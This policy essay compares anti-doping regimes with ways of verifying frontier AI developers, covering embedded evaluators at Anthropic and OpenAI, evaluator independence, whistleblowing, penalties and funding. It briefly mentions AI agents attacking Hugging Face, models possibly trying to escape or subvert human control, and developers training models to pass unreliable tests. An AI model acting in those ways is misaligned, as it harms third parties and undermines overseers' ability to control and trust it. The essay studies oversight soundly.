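Anti-doping agencies must choose whom to test from thousands of athletes. There are far fewer frontier AI developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published safety policies. With so few developers, a verifier can station staff at each one and examine every large training run, which removes much of the sampling problem.

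The small number of leading AI developers causes other difficulties. Numbering samples gives athletes some anonymity, but an evaluator would probably recognise a leading developer's model within minutes. The passport also uses data from a large population to estimate how much healthy athletes differ. With only five developers, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between them would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value, assuming a normal distribution. With 1,000 athletes, the estimate is accurate to within about 5%. An AI verifier would therefore have to rely almost entirely on each developer's own history.

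A low rate of violations is less reassuring among AI developers than among athletes. A sport can survive if 2% of its athletes dope undetected, but an agreement among five developers may collapse if one secretly breaks it, because that developer could gain a lead over all the others.

### Rules without a list of substances

A limit on training computation is the AI rule closest to strict liability for a banned substance, since a run is either above the limit or below it. But computation is only a stand-in for what people worry about. If better methods let developers reach the same abilities with a third of the computation, a limit of 10²⁵ operations permits abilities that used to take 3 × 10²⁵. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) stress in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving compliance with a technical rule doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose.

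The promise to test models before internal use needs more definitions. A training run produces many intermediate versions, and engineers try out some of them. The developers would have to agree which versions count as new models, what counts as use, and how thorough a test must be. Otherwise, two honest companies could behave differently and each accuse the other of cheating.

Rules about research are harder still. Dean and Larsen want companies to report how much computing they devote to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when a company slows down. They admit this work is hard to define precisely, since safety research can also improve a model's abilities. As a check, the company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something else. The sample would have a 96% chance of including a misclassified project if 10% of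 the computing in that group were misclassified, and a 45% chance if 2% were, but somebody would still have to recognise the project from its description.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes checking the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods relevant to frontier AI. Software could do much of the checking to protect privacy, but deciding whether a method is new and relevant takes judgement. Disputes over those decisions would resemble disputes about blood passports more than those about steroids, and a verifier would need independent experts and would have to give developers a right of appeal. For a first agreement, developers would do better to choose a few rules that can be settled with a log or a measurement.

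### When the evidence is a trade secret

An athlete who gives a urine sample loses some privacy, but a rival could not use the sample to compete better. A developer has more to lose from being checked, because its weights, code and training data are its most valuable property and a rival could use them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness needed to prove compliance can make the party being checked less secure.

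The proposals differ in how much they reveal. In ReplayAudit, the auditor sees the data and the saved states of the model, which a customer may accept but a competitor would not. Liu and Sharma's method and the hashing device hide most of the contents. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, inspected by both sides, that would run the checks on secret material and release only the results.

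Choussat and Khoja think the risk of inspectors exposing secrets is overstated. Employees change jobs, researchers publish, and foreign states can probably steal much of the rest, so inspectors would reveal little that rivals could not already learn. This argument is more convincing for general methods than for model weights or unreleased products. A company deciding whether to admit inspectors will also compare the certain exposure with a theft that may never happen. Rivals might still accept inspectors who work under strict confidentiality and report only whether they found a violation.

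How soon verification could begin depends largely on whether it needs new technology. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that about five years of serious effort would make it possible. Baker and colleagues thought that devices in or around the chips needed much more research, while whistleblower programmes and interviews required little preparation. Choussat and Khoja reply that inspectors with full access could start without any new technology. Their argument is strongest for companies within one country, which share a government and courts that can punish leaks. The American and Chinese governments would have to fear AI much more before either opened its leading companies to the other's inspectors.

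## Keeping a verifier of AI developers independent

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside leading American AI companies without waiting for special hardware. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators lasting, employee-like access to verify the company's safety commitments. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same month. But both companies chose their own evaluators and can restrict what they publish, and a sports federation with that much control over its testers would reassure few rivals.

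### Who checks Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and relies on donations, was the first to get this access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six of its staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

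Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a verifier's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, so they know that much of the evidence is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning.

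OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months inside the company, investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

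Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one contract in unusual detail, and states plainly that the access is not "employee-like".

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each member of staff |
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
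| Access | Internal tools, comparable to an employee's access | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block a report | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers covered by the law will not be able to end the checks by withdrawing an invitation, as Anthropic and OpenAI can today. But requiring an audit does not make the auditor independent. If developers choose and pay the auditors, they can replace a strict one the following year. If they also decide what counts as confidential, the public may learn little from the reports.

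Nobody accredits the current evaluators. Transluce will document its working conditions under a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can settle a dispute over access, but its involvement does not show whether Transluce is good at finding deceptive behaviour. WADA, by contrast, tests its laboratories by sending them samples with known contents.

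### How independent is METR?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

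METR's record is better than this suggests. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company it was reviewing would probably not have mentioned that error.

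Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The pilot is the nearest thing so far to a common anti-doping agency for AI, because the same people examined four competitors in the same weeks. But each company took part voluntarily, and its non-public information could be released only with its approval.

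Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Its willingness to criticise makes its reports worth reading, but it cannot force a company to let it stay after a damaging report. A rival also needs more assurance than the public does. OpenAI would have to trust METR's judgement of Anthropic, and a friendship between an evaluator and an Anthropic employee might worry OpenAI even if it had no effect on that judgement.

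### Separating the evaluator, the records and the verdict

Neither AI developers nor their home governments should control the evaluator, the records and the verdict together, as the Russian sports ministry did. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race has much the same motive as a ministry that wants medals.

OpenAI has some of this control in its agreement with Transluce. It approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and holds the records, though Transluce writes the report and can disclose which requests OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction from Apollo's terms. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring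 system for a weekend. If the logs are unclear and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo cannot publish the engineer's account, though it can report that OpenAI declined.

Companies reasonably want some control, since they have secrets to protect and office gossip can be wrong. A developer probably also knows better than an outsider which technical details would help a competitor. These concerns justify security screening and a chance to correct errors, but the developer doesn't need to make the final decision on either. An outside panel could hear appeals when a company rejects an evaluator or a finding. Apollo's terms already forbid redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, but someone other than OpenAI would have to decide when OpenAI had broken that rule.

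### Evidence the developer cannot destroy

A verifier of AI developers should have a copy of important evidence where the developer cannot reach it, as WADA had with a whistleblower's copy of the Moscow laboratory's data.

OpenAI's board committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This protects the findings from a manager who wants to bury them, but the committee belongs to the foundation linked to OpenAI, so a court-appointed custodian or a regulator would be a safer holder. Another evaluator, bound by the same secrecy, could then also review the evidence and might read it differently. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted Anthropic evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to read it.

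Every extra copy can also be stolen, and foreign intelligence services would be interested in an archive of several developers' secrets. The archive should therefore be small. It could hold reports, access logs and encrypted training records, while the developer keeps the model weights and the verifier stores only their fingerprints. If secrets are stolen from the verifier even once, its members may never share any with it again, so storing less evidence is sometimes better.

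### Employees who report a breach

Insiders exposed the Russian doping scheme after outside checks had missed it for years. Employees of AI companies will often be the first to know that their company has skipped a test or hidden a training run.

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One had been the technical contact for an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the software company Hugging Face. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. The three called the reasons pretexts. OpenAI denied retaliation and said they had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information, and not only in their work with outside evaluators.

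The public evidence does not settle who is right, but the case revealed a gap in the law. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the legal analyst Charlie Bullock, who explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect that last group, since a company could hardly keep a secret if any employee could lawfully give it to any organisation concerned with safety.

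A narrower rule would answer most of this objection. The law or the agreement could name one verifier as a protected recipient and protect only reports about a breach of the agreed limits. The rule would then protect an employee who reports a hidden training run, but not one who passes on source code.

The current arrangement at OpenAI makes such reports harder. NPR found that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask, but a frightened employee needs a way to talk without their employer knowing.

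### Penalties agreed in advance

Sports bodies had no agreed penalties for Russia's non-compliance in 2015 and reached different decisions. The White House accord among AI companies is voluntary. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

The threshold from the doping game shows how large a penalty would have to be to deter cheating. Suppose a secret training run is worth $2 billion to a developer if nobody finds out, and the penalty is a $10 million fine. Cheating is profitable until the chance of detection reaches 2,000/2,010, or 99.5%. If the developer instead has to withdraw the model at a cost of $3 billion, the threshold drops to 40%. A verifier might detect 40% of undeclared runs, but it could not detect 99.5%.

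Fixed penalties can also come too early. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) cautioned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled method of measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could test. If a bad result on an unreliable test led to a heavy fine, developers would train models to pass the test or make vaguer promises.

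Some breaches, however, can be identified without such science, such as refusing entry to an inspector, losing a log the developer promised to keep, or exceeding an agreed limit on computing. An agreement could set penalties for these from the start and leave disputed judgements about danger to a later version.

### Money that one member cannot withdraw

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies, whoever pays for the evaluation.

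An assessor that refuses fees can still have a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but an evaluator has an obvious reason to be lenient with a developer that might one day buy it. OpenAI's protocol does include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

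A shared fund would be more stable than payment by a single client, because an evaluator loses all its income if its only client leaves. If the six companies in the accord paid equal shares and one stopped paying after an unwelcome ruling, the verifier would lose a sixth of its income. A reserve equal to one year's budget would cover that gap for six years.

AI companies differ greatly in size, so equal shares of the verifier's funding would burden the smallest, while shares based on computing would make the verifier depend most on the largest. The American dispute over WADA dues shows that even a member paying about 8% can cause several years of trouble. Capping each member's share and collecting payment several years in advance would help, but neither would deter a government or company that no longer wants a verifier.

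### Choosing what gets tested

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An athlete who could be tested only on a date the federation chose would have an advantage similar to the developer's.

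OpenAI's arrangement with METR is an improvement. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and examine intermediate versions of the model. OpenAI still chose the run, although the largest one is a sensible one to assess.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling. If developers promised to test models before internal use, evidence of a breach would nearly always concern an internal model, and an evaluator under Transluce's terms could not publish it. The unredacted findings would go to OpenAI's board committee but not to its rivals.

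Developers can reasonably reply that their engineers know where the problems are and that outsiders may waste weeks on harmless systems. WADA's new rule for Olympic hosts offers a compromise by letting the host's agency share intelligence but not choose which athletes to test. Similarly, a developer could suggest runs to examine, but the evaluator would make the selection and always include some that the developer did not suggest.

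### Four ways to appoint and pay

| Model | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-paid | Developer | Developer | The client can drop a strict evaluator |
| State-licensed | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | Verifiers may compete by being lenient |
| Insurer-backed | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Losses can exceed what an insurer can pay |
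| Government-run | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | The government may favour its own companies |

Developer-paid evaluation can start immediately, which is its main advantage. The other three models all require legislation or a large new institution.

Under state licensing, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to verify them. *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, the record of a workshop run by Fathom, which promotes this model, predicts that competition would drive a "race to the top" in evaluation. It acknowledges that the market has not yet appeared at scale. Connecticut will pilot the idea with up to five licensed verifiers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A California bill that would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits failed in 2026.

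Competition improves quality only if customers want quality, and a developer buying a certificate may prefer an easy examiner. If one of five licensed verifiers is lenient, a developer that can choose could pick it every year. If the state instead assigns a verifier by lot each year, the developer has a 20% chance of getting the lenient one and a 4% chance of getting it two years in a row. The developer can still pay for the verification. Assignment by lot seems the simplest fix to the licensing model, and it would also work for the Illinois audits.

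AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay the claims, which gives it a financial reason to examine the developer properly. That incentive weakens for the largest disasters. If a policy covers $10 billion and an accident causes $200 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 5% of the loss. An insurer would also care little about some breaches of an agreement between rivals. For example, a developer that secretly exceeds a computing limit may gain a decisive lead without injuring anyone who could make a claim.

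Government inspectors can have legal powers to enter a building and demand documents, which no private evaluator has. They are the natural choice for a national rule, and Amodei's comparison with bank supervision also suggests using them. But governments also buy AI systems and want their own companies to beat foreign ones, so foreign rivals would have little trust in a government inspector's certificate.

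### Why Washington and Beijing distrust each other's evaluators

American officials worry that a Chinese evaluator could not refuse a request from Chinese intelligence. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so the state might obtain whatever an inspector learned in an American data centre. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its list of restricted foreign organisations, citing national security. The academy runs one of China's main platforms for evaluating models.

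China has its own reasons to distrust American verification. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary used the result to argue against relying on foreign AI. The findings may have been accurate, but the same department restricts exports of advanced chips to China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied there were any. The suspicion matters because many proposals for checking AI agreements depend on devices in or near the chips.

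Neither government would trust the other's evaluators, and a body staffed only by neutral countries might lack the expertise. Mixed teams are more promising. The Court of Arbitration for Sport commonly lets each side nominate one of three arbitrators, and an AI verifier could build its inspection teams the same way, with both nominees seeing the same evidence. The team would still need a rule for disagreements, and each government would have to let one foreign expert into the facilities being inspected.

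### What AI has no equivalent for

Exclusion is a powerful penalty in sport because a banned sprinter, however fast, cannot win an Olympic medal. A banned AI developer could still use its model internally, perhaps to build a better one. Governments could cut off its chips, public contracts or sales, but a sales ban would also hurt innocent customers. Restricting chips comes closest to exclusion, unless the developer already owns enough of them.

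Nearly all governments have also joined the UNESCO anti-doping treaty, but no comparable treaty obliges them to support checks on frontier AI training. Such a treaty would give inspectors a government commitment to cite when they request a visa or when a company invokes national secrecy law. It would not guarantee cooperation, as the unpaid American dues show.

The third gap is the lack of a court that every party accepts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. WADA could have taken a comparable disagreement with a national agency to CAS, whereas METR could only publish its opinion. American courts could hear such disputes between American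 companies if a contract or law gave them a standard to apply, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to accept an American judge as neutral.

Companies that try to fill these gaps by agreement also face a legal risk. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. A shared verifier could reduce part of the risk by collecting each company's secrets separately and never passing them to the others, but it could not make an unlawful agreement lawful. A limit set by statute would be much safer for the companies, because each would be obeying the law instead of making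 an agreement with its rivals.
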